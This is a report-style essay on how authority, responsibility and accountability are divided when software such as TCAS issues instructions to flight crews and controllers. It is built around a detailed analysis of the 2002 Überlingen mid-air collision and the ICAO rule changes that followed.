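# Authority and responsibility when software directs human teams in control rooms, flight decks and military command

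## What authority and responsibility mean when software gives the instructions

In some workplaces, a computer program gives instructions to a trained team, and the team carries them out. An airliner's collision-avoidance unit, for example, tracks nearby aircraft and issues a resolution advisory if one comes dangerously close. A synthetic voice tells the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, and a display shows the rate to fly. The crew has a few seconds to respond. Neither pilot chose the manoeuvre, and the air traffic controller who assigns their altitudes may not yet know of it. The controller may even be telling them to do the reverse, as happened before the Überlingen collision of 2002.

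Similar programs send new output levels to power stations, guide nuclear operators through emergencies and draft options for a military headquarters. These programs are software agents, meaning that they read a situation and produce instructions or recommendations for people. Some of the most consequential run on fixed rules rather than machine learning. Software agents pose a problem for teams, whose settled ways of deciding who gives orders and who takes the blame were designed for dealings between people.

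This report distinguishes between authority, responsibility and accountability, which people confuse in everyday speech. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision or give an order that others will ordinarily follow. Responsibility is the duty to ensure that an outcome does or does not happen, whoever carries out the action. Accountability applies afterwards, when the accountable person or body has to explain what happened and may be punished or have to pay damages.

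When a captain lets the first officer fly a landing, the first officer has the authority to decide when to raise the nose, but the captain still has the duty to get the aircraft down safely. If the aircraft runs off the end of the runway, the captain will have to explain that to investigators, while the airline compensates the passengers. If an autopilot flies the landing instead, the captain has the same duty, but investigators cannot interview the autopilot as they could the first officer.

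Engineers often treat accountability as part of responsibility. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines responsibility as accountability for the outcome of a task in an organisational, regulatory and legal sense, and authority as the requirement to execute the task. Those definitions suit a simulation, but for real accidents it helps to distinguish responsibility from accountability, because the person who had the duty beforehand may not be the one held accountable afterwards.

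### From information to automatic action

Software can have different degrees of influence over a decision. It may only inform, for example by showing traffic on a screen, or it may recommend an action, which has no effect until someone accepts it. It may instruct, in which case the crew should comply unless they have a recognised reason to refuse. It may also act by itself. The US Air Force has fitted fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent crash into the ground. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on research for the American military, credits the system with saving several lives but says it may make pilots complacent.

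The standard way of grading all this comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator controls a distant submersible and its mechanical arms, and proposed a ladder of ten levels running from full human control to full computer control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the version that most later writers use:

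| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Sets out a full range of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
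| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

In military writing, a person "in the loop" must approve each action, which corresponds to level 5 or lower on this ladder. A person "on the loop" watches a system that will act unless somebody stops it. This is level 6, and also level 7 if there is still time to reverse what the system has done.

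Parasuraman and colleagues also noticed that a single number is not enough, because a machine may be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. They split the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. An airliner's collision-avoidance unit scores high on the first three because it finds the intruding aircraft, predicts the conflict and picks the manoeuvre. It scores low on the fourth because, in the usual installation, a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. The fighter's ground-avoidance system scores high on all four.

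The table has no row for an instruction, however. It grades automation by who performs each step, so it is a poor guide to who has to obey whom. Read strictly, it puts a voice that tells a pilot to climb at level 4, the same level as a satnav suggesting a turn, because a person does the steering in both cases. Yet the pilot may be under a standing order to obey. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a review of how designers divide work between people and machines, make the related point that a low level of automation can in effect command someone who lacks the time or information to judge whether it is right. The reverse happens when an operator constantly overrides a machine with a high rating and does the job by hand.

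Critics have attacked such scales on other grounds, chiefly that they fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. According to the National Academies account, defenders reply that levels can change from moment to moment and that the scales give researchers a systematic way to measure how automation affects attention and workload. Neither argument depends on rank. The scale describes one operator and one computer, which was reasonable for a submersible. It does not specify which of three people in a control room may use the level 6 veto, or what happens if the junior wants to use it and the senior does not.

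Research on newer systems has mostly continued to study one human paired with one machine. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that plan and revise their own courses of action. It also treats one human working with one agent as the manageable case to study, and leaves larger groups for later.

### The work that a mismatch creates

Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) describes what happens to a person who receives solutions from a machine and remains responsible for them. His example is a hypothetical computer system that acts as a consultant, like those artificial intelligence researchers were then building. The user feeds it data, it returns an answer, and the user, who in principle has the final say, accepts or overrides that answer.

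Woods doubted that the power to override a machine was worth much. He argued that users who can only accept or override its output tend to fall into one of two habits. Some routinely reject the output and find reasons to call it unreliable. Others stop overriding it under any circumstances, because the consequences of a wrong override are too serious. He called this the responsibility–authority double-bind, and contrasted it with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

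Users could solve the problem independently and compare their answer with the software's, but Woods was not much impressed by this option because it duplicates work and leaves the double-bind in place. It also takes time that a crew with only seconds to respond doesn't have.

Feigh and Pritchett recast the double-bind as an authority–responsibility mismatch, which a designer can look for. It exists wherever one party decides or acts while another remains responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has to find out what the other is doing, check it and be ready to step in. A chart that shows only who performs which task leaves out this extra work. A person who cannot check the machine knowledgeably can only trust it, with no good basis for deciding how much. People then trust it too much or too little, and an inquiry records either as human error, although the error began with whoever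 divided up the work.

Ijtsma and colleagues tried to count the extra work created when one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. They simulated three aircraft approaching Schiphol airport, with three flight crews and one air traffic controller. They combined five ways of dividing authority between air and ground with five ways of dividing responsibility, and ran all 25 combinations. Whenever one party took an action for which another was responsible, the simulation gave the responsible party a task to monitor it.

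In one combination, the crews controlled their own speed while the controller stayed responsible for it, and authority and responsibility matched for everything else. This mismatch produced three periods of heavy monitoring for the controller, starting 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the run. The last came right after the controller's busiest period of ordinary work. Across all the combinations, each party's total workload depended more on who was responsible than on who had authority.

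The simulated people never erred, delayed or skipped a check, so the figures show how much checking the arrangement requires but not how much of it real people would do. The older literature is pessimistic about how much they would do. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined the classic practice of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, and argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator. Operators need skill to oversee a machine, but they keep up that skill by doing the work the machine has taken over.

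Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking or missing a problem because the machine did not report it, makes matters worse. Reliability encourages this bias. The National Academies committee cites research in which people working with more dependable automation became less likely to hold the critical information they would need to take over. The mismatch therefore leaves the checking to a person whose circumstances discourage it. One remedy is to find mismatches on paper first. *Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* proposes marking the points in a system where an agent has a choice of action, and separately marking the points where an agent identifies the consequences.

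### Where a machine's instruction enters a team's decision

A second person ought to help, and many dangerous jobs have one partly for that reason. The National Academies committee defines a team by common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Members of a good team understand the task and each other's jobs in roughly the same way, so each can anticipate what the others will need. By the committee's definition, people who each report to a superior officer and receive separate orders are not a team. A program that sends each operator individual instructions could therefore take away most of what made a group a team, even if the staffing stays the same.

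Rank settles disagreements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the captain of a domestic US airline flight full control and authority, "without limitation", over the other crew members and their duties, even if the captain holds no certificate for their jobs. Rank is also known to keep juniors quiet. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was occupied with a landing-gear fault. The other two men in the cockpit knew fuel was getting low and had mentioned it, but never forcefully enough to make him land.

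Accidents of this sort led airlines to adopt crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, challenge one another and decide as a team. First officers learn to state a concern, repeat it more bluntly and, as a last resort, take control. Captains learn to ask for the crew's input, so they keep their authority but hear more of what the crew knows.

An instruction from a machine can enter this process in three ways. The first is as evidence, like a fuel gauge reading, which the crew weighs with everything else. Woods favoured this approach, drawing on models that treat the machine and the person as two decision-makers in series. He concluded that the machine's output works better as evidence than as a solution to accept or reject. In these models, the evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased towards raising the alarm, even if it is a good detector.

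Lowering an alarm's threshold to catch more real faults can quickly make each warning less likely to be genuine. In a made-up example, one case in a hundred is a real fault, and an alarm catches 95 per cent of real faults but also goes off in 5 per cent of harmless cases. About one alarm in six is then genuine. A cautious designer lowers the threshold until the alarm catches 99 per cent of real faults. If the alarm's underlying ability to tell the cases apart stays the same, it now goes off in about 17 per cent of harmless cases (assuming bell-shaped noise), and only one alarm in eighteen is genuine.

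Software can also have roughly the standing of a colleague who disagrees, which is the idea behind calling machines teammates. But a captain can ask a first officer "why?" and judge the answer, partly by how worried the first officer looks. Feigh and Pritchett point out that automation has no sense of responsibility and does not worry about consequences, so a captain cannot judge its insistence in the same way. Even explanations from the machine may not solve this. Lou and colleagues argue that when AI agents keep revising their plans, people can share an agent's view of a situation and still have lost real oversight.

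A software instruction can also be an order. The case for this is strongest when time is short and a needless response does little harm. Even if only one alarm in eighteen is genuine, it is worth obeying them all if each false one leads only to a brief climb. But treating the instruction as an order changes authority within the team. A first officer who calls out the unit's instruction to climb is no longer offering an opinion for the captain to weigh, and a captain who hesitates now needs a reason. Regulators, employers and training departments, not the software, decide which of the three applies. If they leave it vague, the crew has to work it out during the emergency.

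### A rule that puts both in one person

American aviation law starts by matching the pilot's authority to the pilot's responsibility. Under section 91.3 of Title 14, set out in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in the same part of the regulations as far as the emergency demands. In the vocabulary above, this is a right to refuse. A pilot who uses it is accountable for doing so, and must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if it asks for one.

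The rule predates most of the software now on flight decks, and it can't by itself keep authority and responsibility together. Aerospace America (2026) reported that Pritchett argued at a 2026 aerospace conference that a pilot, including a remote pilot, can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Every function a pilot hands over therefore creates a small mismatch between authority and responsibility, which the rule was designed to prevent. She also complained that most of these systems cannot detect when they are reaching their limits and alert the pilot, who has to wait for a failure and hope to catch it in time.

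A pilot's final authority matters only as far as the pilot has a chance to use it, and the same is true of an operator in a control room or an officer in a missile battery. Assessing a particular case means asking what the software could order, who could refuse, how long they had, and who was held responsible for the result.

These questions overlap with a list that Boardman and Butcher drew up for a NATO working group in 2019, which the National Academies committee adopts in its discussion of military systems. They say that to have meaningful control, a person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The last two belong under the question of who could refuse, since an operator who can't tell a good instruction from a bad one can make little use of a right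 to reject it. Accountability is not on the list, but it needs its own question because the person held accountable often had none of the five.

Each question can have one answer in the rules and another in practice. A manual may give a crew the right to refuse an instruction, but the crew may not have time to use that right.

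## The Überlingen collision of 2002: the software said climb and the controller said descend

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The airliner, a Tupolev 154M of Bashkirian Airlines, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The cargo jet, a Boeing 757, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels for DHL with two pilots aboard. All 71 people died. Both aircraft had collision-avoidance units that issued orders as designed. The Boeing's captain followed the order from his unit, but the Tupolev's crew descended despite an order to climb, because an air traffic controller had just told them to descend.

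The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau. Its investigators had the voice and data recorders from both cockpits. They also recovered the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer, which had stored the height and climb rate of both aircraft. Readers can therefore follow, almost to the second, how a team dealt with contradictory orders from software and a person.

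### How TCAS II works

Both aircraft carried TCAS II, the second generation of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Aircraft transponders are radios that answer interrogations from ground radar, and a TCAS unit sends its own interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates another aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, finds its bearing with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. The unit needs no equipment on the ground, so it can detect a conflict that controllers have missed.

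The unit then converts distance into time. It tracks how fast the gap is shrinking and estimates how long remains until the two aircraft are at their closest. On a straight collision course, the estimate is just the distance divided by the closing speed. At 21:34:56 (UTC, two hours behind local time) the Tupolev's computer put the Boeing 7.11 nautical miles away. The BFU calculated a closing speed of between 702 and 718 knots. Taking 710 knots:

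7.11 ÷ 710 × 3,600 ≈ 36 seconds

The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, which was 36 seconds later.

Above 20,000 feet, the unit gives a traffic advisory, a voice calling "traffic, traffic", when the estimate drops below 48 seconds. It gives the resolution advisory below 35 seconds. At Überlingen these came 50 and 36 seconds before the collision. After a traffic advisory, pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they shouldn't manoeuvre yet. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the accident by the US aviation regulator, explains that the traffic display is too imprecise to steer by and that any turn or climb at this stage would not be coordinated with the other crew.

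The two units exchange data to coordinate their resolution advisories, so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, and the software avoids sending aircraft across each other's paths, so it ordered the Boeing down and the Tupolev up.

The scheme depends on pilots reacting quickly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, had told states to train pilots to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, at an acceleration of about a quarter of g. The FAA account is stricter and expects the crew to reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute within the five seconds. Even the slower ICAO response would have left enough time. At a quarter of g, an aircraft in level flight reaches 1,500 feet a minute in about three seconds, so a crew that took the full five seconds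 to react would still have had 28 seconds of steady climbing and gained more than 700 feet. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, found in simulations that the first pair of orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

### The last 50 seconds

The table combines the BFU narrative with the timeline in its appendices, which open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* (2004). The Tupolev's commander was at the controls, and an instructor beside him handled the radio.

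| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich control centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet, quickly, because of crossing traffic |
| 38 | Instructor: "Descend!" | | |
| 36 | Commander pushes the control column forward; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" | Controller's message ends |
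| 34 | | Captain switches off the autopilot and starts down | |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says 'climb'." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." Copilot: "Descend?" | | |
| 30 | Commander pulls the column, and the descent stops steepening | | |
| 29 | Throttles come back further | | Controller repeats the instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 27 | Commander pushes again; the descent soon exceeds 2,000 feet a minute | Copilot, away from his seat: "traffic right there" | |
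| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 19 | | | Controller reports traffic at two o'clock, at 36,000 feet |
| 13 | | Crew radios that it is making a TCAS descent | Controller does not hear the message |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot: "It says 'climb'!" | | |
| 5 | Commander begins to pull back | | |
| 2 | | Captain pushes the column fully forward | |
| 1 | Commander pulls back abruptly | | |
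| 0 | Collision | Collision | |

Each aircraft lost about 1,100 feet between the order and the impact. If either had stayed level while the other descended, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart, slightly more than the 1,000 feet that controllers had to maintain at that height. The controller's instruction was late, but it would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had had no TCAS, and TCAS would probably have prevented it if the controller had kept silent.

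The version of the software aboard both aircraft could reverse its orders during an encounter if a crew flew the wrong way. In this case, it could have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. Its designers limited reversals because pilots would soon stop trusting a system that kept switching between up and down. One condition was that the aircraft to be sent up already had to be more than 100 feet above the other. The Boeing and the Tupolev stayed within 100 feet of each other's height as they descended, and the software did not reverse its orders.

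A modification called CP 112 existed before the accident but was not on these aircraft. Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with CP 112 and found that it would have triggered a reversal, with enough separation to avoid the collision. But that result also assumed that the Boeing's captain would have obeyed an order to climb a few seconds after an order to descend.

### Five people in one cockpit

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander, aged 52, was flying the aircraft from the left-hand seat under supervision, because the airline classed Barcelona as an airport in mountainous terrain and required each pilot to make at least two flights there with an instructor. This was his second. The instructor, who was 40 and the airline's chief pilot, sat in the right-hand seat. A navigator sat between and slightly behind them, and a flight engineer sat behind the instructor. The fifth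 man, a qualified copilot with no duties on this flight, had taken a spare seat behind the commander.

There were also conflicting documents about who was in charge. The airline's flight approval named the commander as pilot in command, while the Aviation Ministry's instructions gave that role to the instructor. The BFU concluded that it was the instructor. Nothing on the recording suggests that the two men argued about it, but the commander, who was at the controls, was under assessment even though he was older and more experienced than the instructor (12,070 flying hours against 8,500).

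The crew had more than 36 seconds of warning. More than two minutes before the collision, they noticed the Boeing on their traffic display, about 27 nautical miles away, and everyone but the flight engineer discussed its position and height. The commander then said he had it in sight and pointed out that the display showed a height difference of zero. According to the BFU, by the time of the traffic advisory they expected to have to manoeuvre.

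The controller's instruction matched that expectation. The instructor, who was the senior pilot, called "Descend!" before the controller had finished speaking, and the commander pushed the column forward. The software's order to climb came at that moment. If it had come a few seconds earlier, the crew would not yet have committed to descending. Now obeying it meant reversing a descent that the controller had asked for, the instructor had ordered and the commander had begun.

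Only the copilot objected. Summaries of the accident differ on who answered him, "He is guiding us down". The FAA account attributes the reply to the commander. The BFU attributes it to the pilot in command in its narrative and to the pilot not flying in its analysis, and both terms refer to the instructor. The FAA probably mixed up the two men because of the confusion over who commanded the flight. The difference matters because the instructor was the chief pilot of the copilot's own airline.

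That answer stated a fact about the controller but gave no reason to follow him rather than TCAS. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second transmission cut the exchange short four seconds after it began. That left little time for the blunter second challenge that crew resource management teaches. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised teamwork in full simulated flights. The copilot spoke again eight seconds before the collision, when TCAS ordered a faster climb, but nobody answered.

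Six seconds after the order to climb, the commander pulled on the column, which stopped the descent from steepening. The BFU considered whether he was responding to TCAS or to the copilot, but decided he was more likely adjusting a descent he had started too fast. If he was hesitating, the controller's repeated instruction ended it, and the commander pushed forward again two seconds later.

The Boeing's captain had nobody to discuss the order with, because his copilot had handed over the controls 26 seconds before it came and gone to use the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. The captain switched off the autopilot within two seconds and was descending at 1,500 feet a minute about ten seconds after that. Nobody had given him a contrary instruction, so his response doesn't show that one pilot does better than a crew of five. He had also rehearsed these orders in a simulator. The Tupolev's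 crew had taken the classroom course and practised in a parked aircraft, and neither of its two pilots had ever followed a real resolution advisory.

### One controller in Zurich

The collision happened over Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Swiss control centre in Zurich. Two controllers were on the night shift. At about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance, as was usual on quiet nights. The arrangement was unofficial, but management had known about and tolerated it for years.

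His colleague was left to plan and direct the traffic, guide arrivals into the small airport at Friedrichshafen and stand in for the supervisor. His assistant was not qualified to control aircraft. He had to handle a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen on a second frequency at a second workstation, so he rolled his chair between the two.

Technicians were rebuilding the computer system, so the controller's radar was running in a reduced mode, without the visual alarm that normally warns of a conflict two minutes ahead. An audible alarm still worked and went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The main telephone system was off and the backup was faulty, so seven attempts to ring Friedrichshafen about the Airbus failed while the two other aircraft needed his attention. The centre had posted a technical manager and a coordinator nearby for the night, but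 nobody had told the controller what they were there for, so he did not think to ask them for help.

The BFU calculated that 21:33:49 was the latest time for a normal descent instruction. The controller gave it exactly a minute later. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. He had also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at two o'clock when it was at ten o'clock, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. He gave the wrong height for the Boeing too, because his screen refreshed only every 12 seconds and still showed the plane close to 36,000 feet when it had already descended to about 35,600.

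A German controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger, and his conflict alarm went off more than two minutes before the collision. His centre tried eleven times to reach Zurich by direct line, using the priority button, and heard first an engaged tone and then a ringing one. The Zurich controller answered none of the calls. Zurich's main telephone system was technically available again for the last 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody had told him he could use it.

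The controllers at the Karlsruhe centre knew most about the danger but had no authority over either aircraft. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the controller responsible for the aircraft, whom they could not reach. The BFU thought it right not to try, because a broadcast would have confused everyone and might not have reached either crew. That judgement is reasonable for the last minute but less obviously right for the time of the first alarm, when both aircraft were still flying level and a descent by either would have cleared the conflict.

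*Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004), a study for Eurocontrol, looked for earlier chances to prevent the accident. Johnson found the investigators' account of the staffing thorough, but said they wrote little about how a centre should assess the risks before taking so much equipment out of use. He also thought the Swiss had missed the chance to learn from two earlier near misses with similar features. The BFU describes a May 2001 incident in which the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft get too close.

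### What the manuals told the crews

Whether a TCAS order outranked a controller's depended on regulations and manuals, and these disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves.

The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a lookout and correctly carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another page listed the response to "climb, climb" under recommendations to the crew. But the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS order. A crew told by a controller to descend and by TCAS to climb could not comply with all of these provisions.

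The manufacturer's guide for pilots had a similar flaw. It called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. A later chapter said that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even where it conflicted with the controller's clearance, unless they invoked their emergency authority.

According to the FAA account, a 1978 description of a forerunner of TCAS called it a backup that must not interfere with air traffic control. At a congressional hearing in 1992, the airline pilots' union representative instead asked for a system of last resort that pilots would trust completely and treat as mandatory. A system of last resort takes over because the controller has failed, so it does not give way to the controller as the backup described in 1978 would.

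ICAO's operating procedures did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. They said that TCAS was there to assist pilots, and that nothing in the procedures should stop a pilot in command from using "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO did clearly warn against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, but it put the warning in an annex consisting mainly of technical specifications, where the BFU thought it was badly placed.

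ICAO's rule reflects one of aviation's oldest principles, that the pilot in command has final authority. But that principle assumes that a pilot who refuses an instruction puts only his own aircraft at risk. TCAS issues paired orders to the two aircraft, so if one crew refuses, the other is already manoeuvring on the assumption that it will comply and has no direct way of learning that it hasn't. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the last word, but argued that in such an encounter he has no better basis for a decision than TCAS provides.

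Some documents were better on this point because they distinguished ignoring an order from doing the opposite. Under Germany's aeronautical handbook, pilots could disregard a resolution advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judged that no change of path was necessary, but they should never manoeuvre the opposite way. The Boeing's operator taught the same, working from American guidance. Under that guidance, a crew that does not respond to a resolution advisory in effect takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft safe by other means.

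The rules for controllers also shifted responsibility. Once an aircraft left its assigned height to follow a TCAS order, the controller was no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the aircraft its manoeuvre affected, and he was not to try to change its path after the pilot had reported the manoeuvre. He could follow these rules only if he knew about the manoeuvre, and because TCAS had no working data link to the ground, he relied on a busy crew to tell him by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after the order, as soon as the frequency was free. Until then, the Zurich controller was directing traffic around the Boeing without knowing that, under the rules, he may already have lost part of his responsibility for it.

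### The findings, and three dissents

The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, even after TCAS advised them to climb. It also named three systemic causes. Aviation authorities had integrated TCAS badly into the wider system, and their rules for it were incomplete and partly contradictory. The management of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and it had tolerated one controller working while the other slept.

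The FAA account puts most weight on training. It concludes that both crews were following the procedures they had learned, with the Tupolev's crew putting the controller first and the other crew putting TCAS first. That is partly fair to the Tupolev's crew, but it oversimplifies the evidence, since their own manual prohibited what they did.

Three states objected to parts of the findings, and the BFU printed their objections without comment in the report's appendices. Russia wanted the findings to give more weight to the controller's false report of traffic at two o'clock. It also argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed the software's order to climb, because by then they were at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. The stored data do not support this argument for the first order, which came when the Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet and some 17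 seconds before the controller reported the traffic. The argument has some force for the "increase climb" order, which came eight seconds before the collision.

Russia also said that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the accident, because they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. They could have heard this, but the controller never told the Boeing's crew that they were the crossing traffic. To act on what they heard, they would have had to work that out, infer that the other crew was disobeying its collision-avoidance unit, and disobey their own, all within about half a minute.

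Switzerland asked for a third immediate cause to be added, that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned height of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet a minute. This is true, and the aircraft collided only 110 feet below that height, with only the Boeing's tail fin touching the Tupolev. Levelling off on time might have turned the collision into a very near miss, but the aircraft would still have been far from safely separated. The failure to level off was also an error in carrying out an instruction that the crew should by then have abandoned.

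Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, argued that the findings made individuals look at fault when the system around them had failed. It pointed out that Skyguide's written rules for a controller working alone required working communications and a working visual alarm, and Zurich had neither that night. Bahrain asked why managers who knew about the maintenance had not insisted on two controllers. It also wanted the conclusions to address the Tupolev crew's teamwork, because the crew had seen the conflict developing but had not agreed on a plan. Bahrain's dissent is the most persuasive of the three on both points. The crew had two minutes to agree on what to do if TCAS and the controller disagreed, but only four seconds once the instructions conflicted.

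### The same conflict in Japan, 17 months earlier

A very similar conflict had already occurred on 31 January 2001, when a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 was climbing near Yaizu, Japan, as a DC-10 of the same airline approached in level flight. According to the FAA, a controller at the Tokyo control centre received a conflict alert, confused the two flight numbers and told the 747, instead of the DC-10, to descend. The 747 had just started descending when its TCAS ordered it to climb, but the crew kept following the controller's instruction. The DC-10 was also descending, as its own TCAS had ordered.

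This time the crews could see each other, and just before the aircraft's paths crossed, the 747 dived to pass underneath. The manoeuvre seriously injured seven passengers and two cabin attendants. The 747 alone carried more than 400 people. At Überlingen the Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but at night, with nothing to compare them with, they could not judge its height or path by eye until it was too late.

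Both aircraft in the Japanese case belonged to one airline, which also casts doubt on the idea that differences in training between carriers fully explain the crews' responses. In both events, the controller gave an instruction, the crew began to follow it, and TCAS then ordered the opposite manoeuvre. A rule that gives TCAS precedence has to be strong enough to make a crew abandon a manoeuvre it has already started on a controller's instructions.

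Japanese investigators urged ICAO to stress that pilots should always comply with a resolution advisory. They had spent several months on their recommendations and issued them a few weeks after the collision at Überlingen.

### Who answered for it

German law requires accident investigators to work to prevent further accidents and bars them from assigning blame or liability. The recommendations in the BFU report are still a fair guide to who had to put things right. Of the 19 that Johnson tabulates, ten went to the Swiss aviation office and covered staffing, alarms, telephones and controller training. Six went to ICAO, starting in October 2002 with a recommendation to give TCAS priority over controllers, which later became the rule. Two went to Russia's aviation authority and covered crew training. The FAA received the only one about the manufacturer, which was for a clearer manual.

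Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly (FlightGlobal, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). On the day the report appeared, the Swiss government acknowledged that people in Switzerland had made some of the errors behind the disaster, and announced that President Joseph Deiss had written to the Russian president to apologise (Swiss Federal Council, *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident*, 2004).

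## Flight decks since Überlingen: when pilots must obey software and when they may refuse

In 2003, the year after the Überlingen collision, ICAO amended its procedures to settle the question the Tupolev's crew had faced. Pilots who receive a resolution advisory (RA) must "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

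According to a later ICAO letter, training guidance that ICAO sent to governments as an attachment in August 1997 said that pilots with conflicting instructions "should" follow the software. The 2003 amendment, which ICAO's governing council approved, made this mandatory by putting "shall" in the operating procedures.

Europe has written the same duty into law. The British copy of the European rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, refers to the equipment as ACAS, the regulators' general name for systems such as TCAS II. It requires crews to respond immediately, comply with any change in the order, deviate no further than they need to, and tell the controller as soon as their workload allows. Even if they distrust the software, they must leave the equipment in the mode that issues orders unless it is out of service, an abnormal procedure says otherwise or the aircraft's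 performance is limited.

### What a crew may still refuse

A crew need not follow an advisory if doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. ICAO's notes to the procedures give stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over collision avoidance. Some installations enforce part of this ranking automatically. According to the British Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 3235*, a terrain warning suppresses resolution advisories on the aircraft that receives the warning, but the other aircraft in the conflict may still receive an advisory.

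The exception applies to the duty to respond. The European text has no exception to the ban on manoeuvring the opposite way, so a crew with a good reason to refuse a climb should normally stay level. FlightGlobal reported a safety notice that applied this ban to aircraft near their maximum altitude: if the software orders a climb, the pilots should "climb at least a little" and not descend. A crew recovering from a stall may have to lower the nose whatever the software orders, but the stall warning then takes priority over that order.

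Whether pilots may refuse an advisory because they can see the other aircraft is more disputed. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory, and that visual judgement can mislead, particularly at night. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists seeing what appears to be the conflicting aircraft among the most common reasons for not following an advisory, but rejects it as an excuse. In the United States, however, crews may decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the intruder by eye and can keep safely clear of it.

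### When the controller stops being responsible

ICAO's rules for controllers, which SKYbrary's *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* reproduces, still suspend the controller's responsibility for separation when an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory or its pilot reports one. After a pilot's report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

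The controller becomes responsible again on acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance, not on receiving that report. If the aircraft is still returning to its clearance, the controller can instead issue a different one, and becomes responsible again when the crew acknowledges it. For a short time, therefore, a controller may again give instructions to an aircraft without being responsible for its separation from the others involved.

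As in 2002, a controller can lose this responsibility without knowing it. Modern transponders can automatically send details of an advisory to the ground, and a message on the controller's screen could solve much of this problem. But under the rule as written, responsibility ends when the aircraft departs from its clearance or the pilot reports the advisory, whatever the screen shows.

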